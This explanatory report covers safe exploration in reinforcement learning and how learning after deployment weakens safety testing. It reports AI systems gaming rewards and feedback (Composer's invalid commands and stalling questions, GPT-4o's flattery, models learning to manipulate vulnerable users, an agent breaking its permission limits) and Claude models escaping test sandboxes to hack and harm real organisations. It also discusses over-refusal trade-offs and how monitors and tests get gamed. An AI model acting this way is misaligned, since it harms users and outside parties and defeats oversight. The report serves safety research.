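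Algorithms designed for worlds without traps can be dangerous in worlds that have them. Kosoy points out that methods with a phase of random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose the short route to the packing table runs past an unguarded drop, and the robot falls on one in 200 trips by that route. An $\epsilon$-greedy robot that already prefers the long route still takes the short one on 5 trips in 100, so it falls on one trip in 4,000 and has about an 8% chance of surviving 10,000 trips.

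Designers can shrink $\epsilon$ over time, but then the robot may stop exploring too early. For example, if it explores on trip $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, it will make fewer than two exploratory trips on average even if it runs forever, which is fairly safe but teaches it almost nothing.

### Exploring until something breaks

Vanishing regret is a demanding standard in a world with traps, because it compares an agent with one that behaved perfectly from the beginning. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examine a much weaker standard and find that an agent that meets it still ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

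Let $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the best value that any policy could achieve from that point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1. "Computable" means that a computer program could calculate the environment's probabilities to any accuracy, so the class includes worlds that change over time, hide information or contain traps. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may go on making expensive experiments for ever if they become rare enough.

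The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". The agent may receive the maximum reward any number of times, but its value must not approach 1, which would mean almost perfect rewards for ever. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Pick any course of action that a program could carry out in some recurring situation, such as driving off the loading dock. Suppose the agent has tried it five times and will never try it again.
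2. Some computable environment matches the real one exactly until the sixth attempt and then pays the maximum reward for ever. Nothing in the agent's history rules this environment out.
3. In that environment, an agent that never makes the sixth attempt falls short of the best possible value for ever, so it is not asymptotically optimal.
4. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment must therefore make the sixth attempt. The same argument applies to the seventh, and so on without end.
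5. If every attempt has a chance of at least $\varepsilon$ of causing some event, the chance that the event has not happened after $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero.

It follows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that from some time on the agent has no recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because an agent in the real world would have to lose most of its other abilities too. For weakly optimal agents the conclusion is slightly milder, since opportunities for the event may continue if they become rare enough.

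An agent in a trap still satisfies the definition, because the formula compares it with the best policy from its current position, and no policy does well from there. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, had already noticed that an agent can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by steering into traps, where the best behaviour is simple to learn.

The theorem's practical reach is limited because it applies to agents that must do well in every computable environment, including worlds where the sixth leap off a loading dock leads to paradise. If the designers rule out such worlds, the proof no longer shows that the agent must leap. Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tried it, although he could not prove that he was right not to. The team chose such a wide class of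 environments because they wanted to cover advanced agents in the real world, which does not reduce to a short list of states. They conclude that the difficulty will not disappear as AI improves.

The theorem also doesn't say how soon destruction will happen. It allows for an agent that tries a dangerous manoeuvre only at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, the manoeuvre has a 0.7% chance of destroying it in the first million steps. Destruction is certain if the agent runs forever, but a warehouse robot is taken out of service long before destruction becomes likely.

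An agent can be optimal in the limit in every conceivable world only if it keeps experimenting after deployment. Nobody should want such an agent in a dangerous world, so the result is a stronger argument against this standard of optimality than against exploration.

### An agent too afraid to explore

A Bayes-optimal agent weighs the danger of each experiment against its possible benefit. How much the agent explores depends on its prior, and Leike and Hutter show that a bad prior can stop it from exploring at all.

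Their construction, which they call the dogmatic prior, starts with an arbitrary policy $\pi$. The prior gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows $\pi$ and pays nothing for ever after the first departure from it. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step by always taking the long route, and its prior gives a 95% probability to a world where any other route leads to zero reward for ever. Even if every other world paid the maximum of 1, leaving the long route would be worth no more than

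$$0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.05,$$

so the robot never leaves it. Experience does not correct the fear, because the feared world and the ordinary one produce identical observations along the long route. Leike and Hutter prove that such a prior exists for every computable policy, and that the agent departs from the policy only if it expects almost no reward from continuing. One of their examples is an agent that predicts a sequence of bits and earns 1 for every correct answer. A dogmatic prior can hold it to a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random.

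They built these priors to make a point and describe them as unnatural, so the proof does not show that a sensible prior makes an agent avoid exploring. A Bayes-optimal agent can also have good reasons not to explore, like the robot that expected almost every dock to be busy. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, with an even chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the action still pays nothing at step 100, the chance that it will ever pay has fallen to about 1%. Another trial is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it.

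A reasonable prior does not make an agent cautious. Suppose an untried action has a 60% chance of permanently raising the reward from 0.5 to 1 and a 40% chance of permanently cutting it to 0. The expected reward is 0.6, which is higher than 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent takes the action despite the 40% chance of losing all future reward. People who operate dangerous equipment usually want a stricter rule, or a way for the agent to learn more before it acts.

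### Letting somebody else explore

A person who already knows which actions are safe can show an agent by taking them. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to such a mentor. Mentee assigns probabilities to the environments it might be in and to the ways its mentor might behave. At every step, it calculates how much it expects to learn by letting the mentor act for a while, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, its probability of handing over control falls to zero.

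In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and may do better, because it can combine things it has seen the mentor do. The designers need a mentor they trust not to cause the disaster they fear. Mentee's exploration is as safe as that mentor, but its other actions have no such guarantee, because it may generalise badly from what it has seen and enter a trap while trying to earn reward. The guarantee also assumes ideal Bayesian calculations, which real programs can only approximate.

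Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. On average, one square in five held a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. Even an aimless mentor can therefore be useful if it knows where the dangers are, but few real mentors know the position of every trap.

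Kosoy's agent also hands decisions to an adviser, but has a more explicit rule for when. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it lets the adviser act and watches. The adviser must never enter a trap and must choose a best action with at least some small probability. In a problem without traps, an adviser who acts at random is good enough.

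Under these conditions, regret grows more slowly than the agent's planning horizon, which is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps for a discount factor $\gamma$. Total regret is on the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$, and the number of decisions the agent hands over is on the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these are 1,000 and 10, before multiplying by constants that rise steeply with the number of hypotheses. The agent achieves the vanishing regret that the two doors seemed to rule out by consulting someone at the doors. Kosoy's proof requires a finite set of states and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and the designers must fix the horizon in advance.

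### Knowing when to ask

An agent in the real world hardly ever sees exactly the same situation twice, so it cannot wait until the mentor has demonstrated every one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume instead that an action which was safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action $a$ in situation $x$, and $m(x)$ is the mentor's action there, they require

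$$\big|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The right-hand side is a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations. A nurse who has learned the right dose for a 70 kg patient will probably do little harm by giving the same dose to a 71 kg patient.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. Suppose situations fall into 10,000 groups, and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help predict the right action in another. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 groups, and about half of its guesses are wrong. In their construction with $L = 1$, a wrong guess causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average, but the agent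 makes around 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than one in 50,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in a world without catastrophes. It then learns the pattern from occasional questions, and asks an extra question whenever the action it proposes has no precedent in a similar situation. The agent makes few mistakes because it has learned the pattern, and the extra questions limit how bad each mistake can be. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the total chance of a catastrophe beyond the mentor's own risk goes to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks.

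In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended the guarantee to reward. Their agent performs nearly as well as the mentor in an unlimited range of situations, with traps and without resets. Its regret and its number of questions both grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps require about 32,000 questions if $n$ is 1 and more than 500,000 if $n$ is 10. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, and a mentor would have to answer questions about such images almost continuously. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which no existing detector can do. They suggest that an initial dataset could greatly reduce the number of questions.

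This agent keeps learning after deployment, but only from its mentor's answers. Its algorithm ignores the rewards of its own actions, so it doesn't learn by trial and error. That may be the best arrangement for dangerous decisions, although the proof guarantees only the mentor's level of performance. To discover methods better than its mentor's, an agent needs information from another source.

### Limits on expected harm

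Designers can also let the agent experiment for itself within a limit. The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost for harm to the reward. The agent maximises its reward subject to the condition that its expected total harm per episode, $J_c$, stays within a budget:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Many algorithms satisfy the condition only at the end of training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, a 2026 paper, warns that violations during training can be serious, particularly when the agent tries new states or actions. An agent that learns after deployment has to satisfy the condition in every episode.

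*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that guarantees an agent's total harm stays within a budget while it learns. The method starts from a cautious policy, which developers can train in a simulator or from a fixed dataset with pessimistic estimates. Before each action, the agent adds the harm it has already done to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if it takes this action and the cautious policy then takes over. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over immediately. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. Ignoring discounting, it may take an action if the estimated future harm is 5, but an estimate of 7 would bring the total to 11 and trigger the handover.

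The agent does its riskier practice inside a learned model of the environment. A simulated run ends wherever the cautious policy would have taken over in reality, and from that point the agent gets credit only for the reward that policy would have collected. It therefore looks for behaviour that brings more reward without triggering a handover. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its budget in every episode and its policy approaches the best one the budget allows. They report that SOOPER did substantially better than rival methods on safety and performance in standard benchmarks, and they also tested it on a physical system.

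The guarantee depends on a cautious policy that is safe from the first day, a model whose estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable, and someone to reset the agent after each episode. The last condition is hard to meet when a mistake is permanent. A budget for expected harm also permits rare disasters. If a crash counts as one unit of harm and the budget is 0.01 per episode, an agent can crash in an average of one episode in 100 and still comply. At that rate, it has a 63% chance of crashing at least once in 100 episodes.

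Other recent methods offer similar guarantees under similar conditions. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Vignola, Lee and colleagues require the agent to satisfy its limits in several plausible models of the environment at once, and they tested this in simulation and on real robots. The method in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps violations below a bound throughout training if the first policy is already safe; otherwise, violations fall to that level gradually. It was tested on a humanoid robot and a small drone that avoided collisions, among others. Both used policies trained in simulation and not trained further, so these tests support careful training before deployment but don't show that an agent can learn safely afterward.

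To guard against rare disasters, designers sometimes replace the average outcome with a measure of the worst outcomes, such as the mean of the worst 5%. In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) argue that the standard measures do not suit an agent that never stops learning. One common kind assesses the total result at a fixed end date. If that date is finite, the measure ignores everything that happens later, and if there is no end date, the agent would need unlimited memory. Another kind builds up the assessment step by step, but it does not allow the agent to change its mind about which of two prospects is riskier, as a learning agent must be able to do. Rojas and Lee propose a class of long-run measures that avoids both problems. Their objection rests on disputable axioms, but it identifies a real gap, because most tools for limiting risk come from problems with a known end.

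### Shields that block dangerous actions

A shield is a separate program that removes dangerous actions from the agent's choices before the agent picks one. In each state, the shield calculates the probability that each action will lead to a listed unsafe state, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. The agent can then explore the remaining actions freely.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in a small grid world where an agent can slip into lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents stayed away from the lava, committed only a few safety violations and earned high rewards early in training. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. A good average reward is therefore weak evidence that an agent has stopped making dangerous mistakes.

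One drawback of a shield is that it limits the agent's freedom. If the best route runs close to the lava, a strict shield will block it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) therefore rates shields on both the safety of the agents they protect and the share of actions they still allow. In some environments, no threshold works well. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes randomly generated problems in which so many actions risk eventually leading to a trap that a completely safe policy may not exist.

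A shield also needs an accurate model of the dangers, but agents usually have to learn after deployment because nobody has such a model. Designers can estimate one from data, but a simple estimate may be far too optimistic. If an action has caused no accident in 20 trials, the observed accident rate is zero, but the true rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 trials without an accident to establish a rate below 1%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that shields based on simple estimates often allow high rewards but have no guarantee and can lead to unsafe behaviour. Its own shields account for uncertainty in the estimates, so they must block more actions when data is scarce.

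The shield can also improve as the agent gathers experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this by updating the shield's model every 1,000 episodes and counting the unsafe episodes. That count is a sensible measure for a simulated agent, but where a single unsafe episode is fatal, the shield has to be good enough to prevent the first one.

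People can act as shields too, by watching the agent and vetoing its choices. Cohen and colleagues think this is better than Mentee's approach if the mentor can recognise a dangerous action when the agent proposes it, but they doubt that mentors always can. For example, a pilot may never try a certain sequence of control movements simply because it is strange, and may not recognise the danger when a machine suggests it.

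### Practice behind a sealed boundary

All these methods depend on some prior knowledge of the dangers. An agent can gain some of this knowledge by practising beforehand, if what it learns in practice still holds after deployment. Plaut and colleagues accept that laboratory training can make errors recoverable, but argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet situations that the laboratory did not contain.

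Practice before deployment is safer only if the agent's actions stay inside the practice environment, and in 2026 language models acted outside it in several tests. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models under test had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and published a fuller assessment in September.

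All four cases happened before deployment, during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model mistook a real company for its similarly named fictional target, deleted records and copied user data. Another published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. A third broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. The models were being evaluated, not trained, so these are not examples of learning that went wrong. But trial-and-error training depends on the same kind of isolation from real systems and may involve far more attempts.

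In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September, after further study, it had concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. An agent that treats its surroundings as a simulation will try things it might otherwise avoid, which makes trial and error informative in a sealed environment but dangerous outside one.

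The incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other case as serious. But most of those models probably had no way out, so the total is weak evidence of what a model does when it has one. In a simulated reconstruction of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful software, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the rate was about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, because the models said, correctly this time, that the reconstruction was a simulation.

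Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It has since strengthened those environments and its monitoring, and set requirements for outside partners who test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It does not think isolation is enough, and wants the models to behave well when the other protections fail.

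## What continued learning does to safety testing

Developers judge whether an agent will behave well mainly by testing it before release, including in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The results are useful only if the released agent behaves like the tested one. A frozen policy with no memory does so automatically, but an agent that keeps learning may not.

### How test results go out of date

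The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains the problem with an imaginary coding assistant. Before release, evaluators confirm that it refuses to write malicious software. It then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its work. Many users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less often. It also picks up knowledge of security flaws from the researchers who use it. After six months, the evaluators' report no longer describes the model in use. The example does not measure the size of this risk.

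Other approvals also lapse when the weights change. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews and outside sign-offs, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. It considers losing this certification a greater drawback of continual learning than the computing time required.

Developers could repeat the tests after every update, as Cursor does with its coding agent. But Chan's keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, first given in 2025 and updated in February 2026, warns that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually. When copies of the agent learn separately, each one needs its own tests. If every policy has to pass the 300 accident-free trials that establish an accident rate below 1%, a fleet of 1,000 robots needs 300 trials per update when the robots share one policy and 300,000 when each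 robot learns on its own.

Freezing the weights solves only part of the problem. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) distinguishes learning within a single session, in a memory store that lasts between sessions, and in the weights. Language-model products already use the first two widely, so two people's copies of the same model can come to behave differently in ways that a test of a fresh copy does not detect.

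Changes to an agent's memory are easier to undo than changes to its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Restoring an older copy of the weights also discards everything useful the agent has learned since. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends that operators keep versions of both memory and weights, test behaviour after updates, and record which memory or update preceded a harmful decision.

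### Experiments in which safety training eroded

Until now, safety training has usually come last, so no later training could overwrite it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "last-mover advantage" and argues that learning after deployment removes it.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two small open models on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They then gave each model 240 harmful requests. Averaged over all six orders of the tasks, the share of requests that Llama-3-8B complied with rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. For Mistral-7B it rose from 52.1% to 68.7%. The order mattered a great deal. Llama's rate was 10.4% after training on science questions alone but averaged 47.7% when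 that task came last, so testing each task separately would have underestimated the increase.

A common remedy is to mix old material into the new training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. They trained the model either to imitate the safe answers in those examples or to keep its outputs on them close to the original model's. The table gives averages over three orderings of the tasks. The harmless requests were ones that sounded dangerous.

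| Later training | Mistral: harmful requests obeyed | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests obeyed | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and original outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

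Training on the tasks alone made the models more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests. Imitating safe answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance but made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless requests. Keeping the original outputs preserved the original model's faults as well as its strengths. Scores on the three tasks were similar under all of these methods, so a company that monitored only task performance would have missed these changes.

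Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, found even greater erosion and a more successful remedy. They trained Llama-2-7B on medicine, law and programming in turn. Its safety score, an average of measures of refusal, truthfulness and freedom from bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6 out of 100. Their method uses 500 examples to estimate which directions of change in the weights most affect safe behaviour. It collects these directions in a matrix $V$ and removes most of the corresponding part of each update $g$. In its strictest form, the new update is

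$$\tilde{g} = g - VV^\top g.$$

After each subject, the method also tests the model on 200 harmful requests and retrains it if refusals have fallen by more than 5%. The final safety score was 85.2, and performance in the three subjects was only 1.3 points lower than with unrestricted training.

Both experiments used fixed datasets, so the models did not learn from the results of their own actions. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) comes closer by using reinforcement learning to train an agent on tasks with limited permissions. The agent broke the limits in 27.1% of attempts before training, 75.0% after training that rewarded only the work, and 8.3% when the feedback also covered safety. Its score for useful work rose from 0.68 to 0.91 with the work-only reward but only to 0.69 with safety feedback, so the extra work probably came largely from breaking the rules. The safety-trained agent still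 used wider permissions in 93.8% of attempts where it was allowed to, so it had not just become reluctant to use them. Trial and error can therefore weaken or strengthen safe behaviour, depending on the reward.

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay frozen. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it built up a memory of strategies over three rounds of software repairs. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect when the memory contained only harmless web tasks. The share of harmful tasks that the agent carried out rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

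Zhao and colleagues then replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, and the two rates were 38% and 17%, so the content of the memories was responsible rather than the longer input. Their explanation is that an agent learns from memories of completed tasks how to get things done but not when to stop. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but made the agents refuse more harmless requests, the same trade-off that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found in weights.

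### Whether an agent's goals could change

An agent that refuses less often may still have the goals it started with. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways the goals could also change during use, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Possible cause | What people have observed | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from one job spread to other behaviour | Narrow training on bad behaviour has made language models misbehave more broadly | Ordinary work could do the same to an agent that learns on the job |
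| The agent reflects on its values and simplifies them | Human philosophers do this | A deployed agent could do it and keep the result |
| Goals pass from one copy of a model to another | Chatbot personas have persuaded users to share prompts that recreate them | Goals could pass directly through shared memories or weights |

The best-supported concern is that the agent may learn lessons its developers didn't intend. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a harmless case in which rewarding a "nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. Before release, developers can remove training tasks that have such side effects. After release, the agent learns from whatever work it gets, and some jobs reward bad habits. The LessWrong post compares this to people in sales, who often become better at manipulating others.

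A more speculative argument is that an agent could change its values by reflecting on them. An agent told to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases in which these aims conflict, and it might settle the conflict by ranking one above the others. Without memory, it would lose that conclusion at the end of the session, but an agent that learns could keep it and apply it everywhere. This might be an improvement, since people also refine their values through reflection, but nobody can predict the outcome, which makes safety testing difficult.

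According to the post, these risks are much more serious if updates can take the agent arbitrarily far from its tested version and people can't read what it has learned. It describes companies as somewhat unlikely to release such agents to the public, though they might use them internally. Memories written in ordinary language have an advantage because a monitor can read them along with the agent's reasoning.

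### When users' reactions are the reward

Live feedback can teach an agent to exploit the way its developers measure success. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its coding agent, Composer, issued an invalid command to read a file or run a program. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never earned a negative reward. Cursor now counts these commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written.

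An agent can pick up similar shortcuts from memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good feedback, even though this went against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical assistant reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers designed the records to encourage the shortcut, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often this happens in real use.

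OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too eager to please, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Retesting every version therefore helps only if the tests measure the behaviour that has changed.

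Manipulation is harder to detect if it affects only a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. At that rate, an inspector who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Extra safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Real users may react differently from simulated ones, but using their ratings as the reward creates the same incentive to manipulate them.

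### The argument that learning makes agents safer

A frozen policy's test results can also go out of date. Behdin and colleagues argue that fixed policies either become unsafe as the world changes or need people to intervene, which has its own risks. The industrial arm with worn joints, for example, may become dangerous even though its weights have not changed. Behdin and colleagues add that a continually learning agent could adapt to new safety rules, and they recommend continuous monitoring with a fallback policy in case the agent behaves unexpectedly.

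This is a good argument against testing a policy once and leaving it alone, but a weaker one against periodic retraining with tests before each release. Freezing the policy also lets evaluators repeat old tests under new conditions and attribute any difference in the results to the conditions. If the agent is still learning, they have to work out whether the new conditions or the learning caused the change.

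Learning can improve a safeguard directly. *LiSA* (2026) describes a filter that decides whether to allow or refuse each request to an AI system. The underlying filter stays fixed, but users report its mistakes, and the developers periodically use these reports to update its memory of rules. Because reports can be wrong, the filter applies a broad rule only when enough evidence supports it.

The most general argument for continued training as a safeguard is Christiano's *Low stakes alignment*. It concerns situations in which no small number of decisions matters much. If an agent starts to behave badly, its developers collect new data and retrain it before the errors add up to anything serious. They don't have to anticipate every difficult case, because the agent trains on the cases that actually arise. Christiano's target is for the total loss, compared with an agent that has the right aims,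 to grow no faster than

$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the most that one decision can change the outcome, $k$ is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. Suppose a warehouse robot's worst mistake costs \$1 and retraining takes effect after 1,000 decisions. Ignoring constants, the limit on average loss is 10 cents per decision over 100 million decisions and 1 cent over 10 billion. But if one decision could burn down a warehouse worth \$50 million, the limit over 10 billion decisions would be \$500,000 per decision, which is too high to be useful.

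The argument assumes that the developers have a reward that measures what they want. The Composer and GPT-4o cases show how hard such a reward is to create, and further training on a faulty one can make behaviour worse. The mathematical guarantee also holds only for models simpler than neural networks, although Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks. He accepts that low-stakes situations can still be dangerous if people don't understand what AI systems are doing, because things could get worse through thousands of small changes.

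Continued training offers much less protection against an irreversible act. An agent that has learned from a million decisions is no better prepared for the next one than an agent frozen after the same training. If that decision causes a catastrophe, later updates cannot undo it. Christiano's argument assumes that this case does not arise and that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training. Learning after deployment can still help indirectly if smaller, recoverable failures come first and developers recognize the danger in time.

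### Testing an agent that keeps changing

Since nobody can fully test every version of an agent that learns separately for each user, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how the agent changes. Evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories, some ordinary and some hostile. They would pause the learning at regular intervals to test each copy. They could then use the results to train a monitor to predict whether a deployed agent is heading towards bad behaviour.

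The method works only if the simulated histories resemble real ones and small differences between them stay small. In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly. If a difference in behaviour doubles every 100 interactions, it grows about a thousandfold in 1,000, so accurate long-range forecasts become impossible. An agent may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations may not reveal the bad ones. If one history in 1,000 leads to a bad pattern, 500 simulations have a 61% chance of missing it. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how common these problems are in practice. They suggest designing agents to make the problems less likely, for instance by limiting how much experience an agent can accumulate or rolling back its learning when forecasts become unreliable.

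Frequent testing can distort the results. Chan warns that if test results feed into the agent's training, the agent may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Some checks, such as whether the agent behaves consistently, may still work when the right answer changes over time. For example, a self-driving car should obey the same traffic laws by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since its release. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied such checks to continual learning and that they are unlikely to be enough on their own.

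The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests examining the model's internals after each update to see whether the mechanisms behind refusal are still intact. Such a check can show that a model has changed, but not necessarily whether the change is dangerous. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In Mistral, the pattern changed by about the same amount when training on tasks made the model less safe as when training on safe answers made it much safer.

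### Rules for systems that learn after approval

Regulators face the same problem when they approve a product that will keep changing. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that continual learning could undermine rules that focus on the model itself, because a model safe at release could lose its safety training or learn from data that malicious users supply. It suggests monitoring after deployment as a possible response.

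The EU's AI Act allows for continued learning in "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, changes in a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance in the documents for the original assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts.

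The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might let a company use images from new hospitals to retrain a program that reads scans, provided that the program still detects a specified share of tumours. The agency's guidance covers both automatic updates and those that people release.

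Both systems suit learning that improves a known function within preset limits. They are harder to apply to an agent that explores, because its developers may want it to find methods nobody could have described beforehand. The provider of such an agent has to restrict what it can learn or seek a new assessment when it changes substantially. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a proposal by Vokinger and colleagues to keep monitoring medical devices after approval and run standard tests while they learn. That is practical for a device with one narrow task, but much harder for a general-purpose assistant that learns separately from millions of users.
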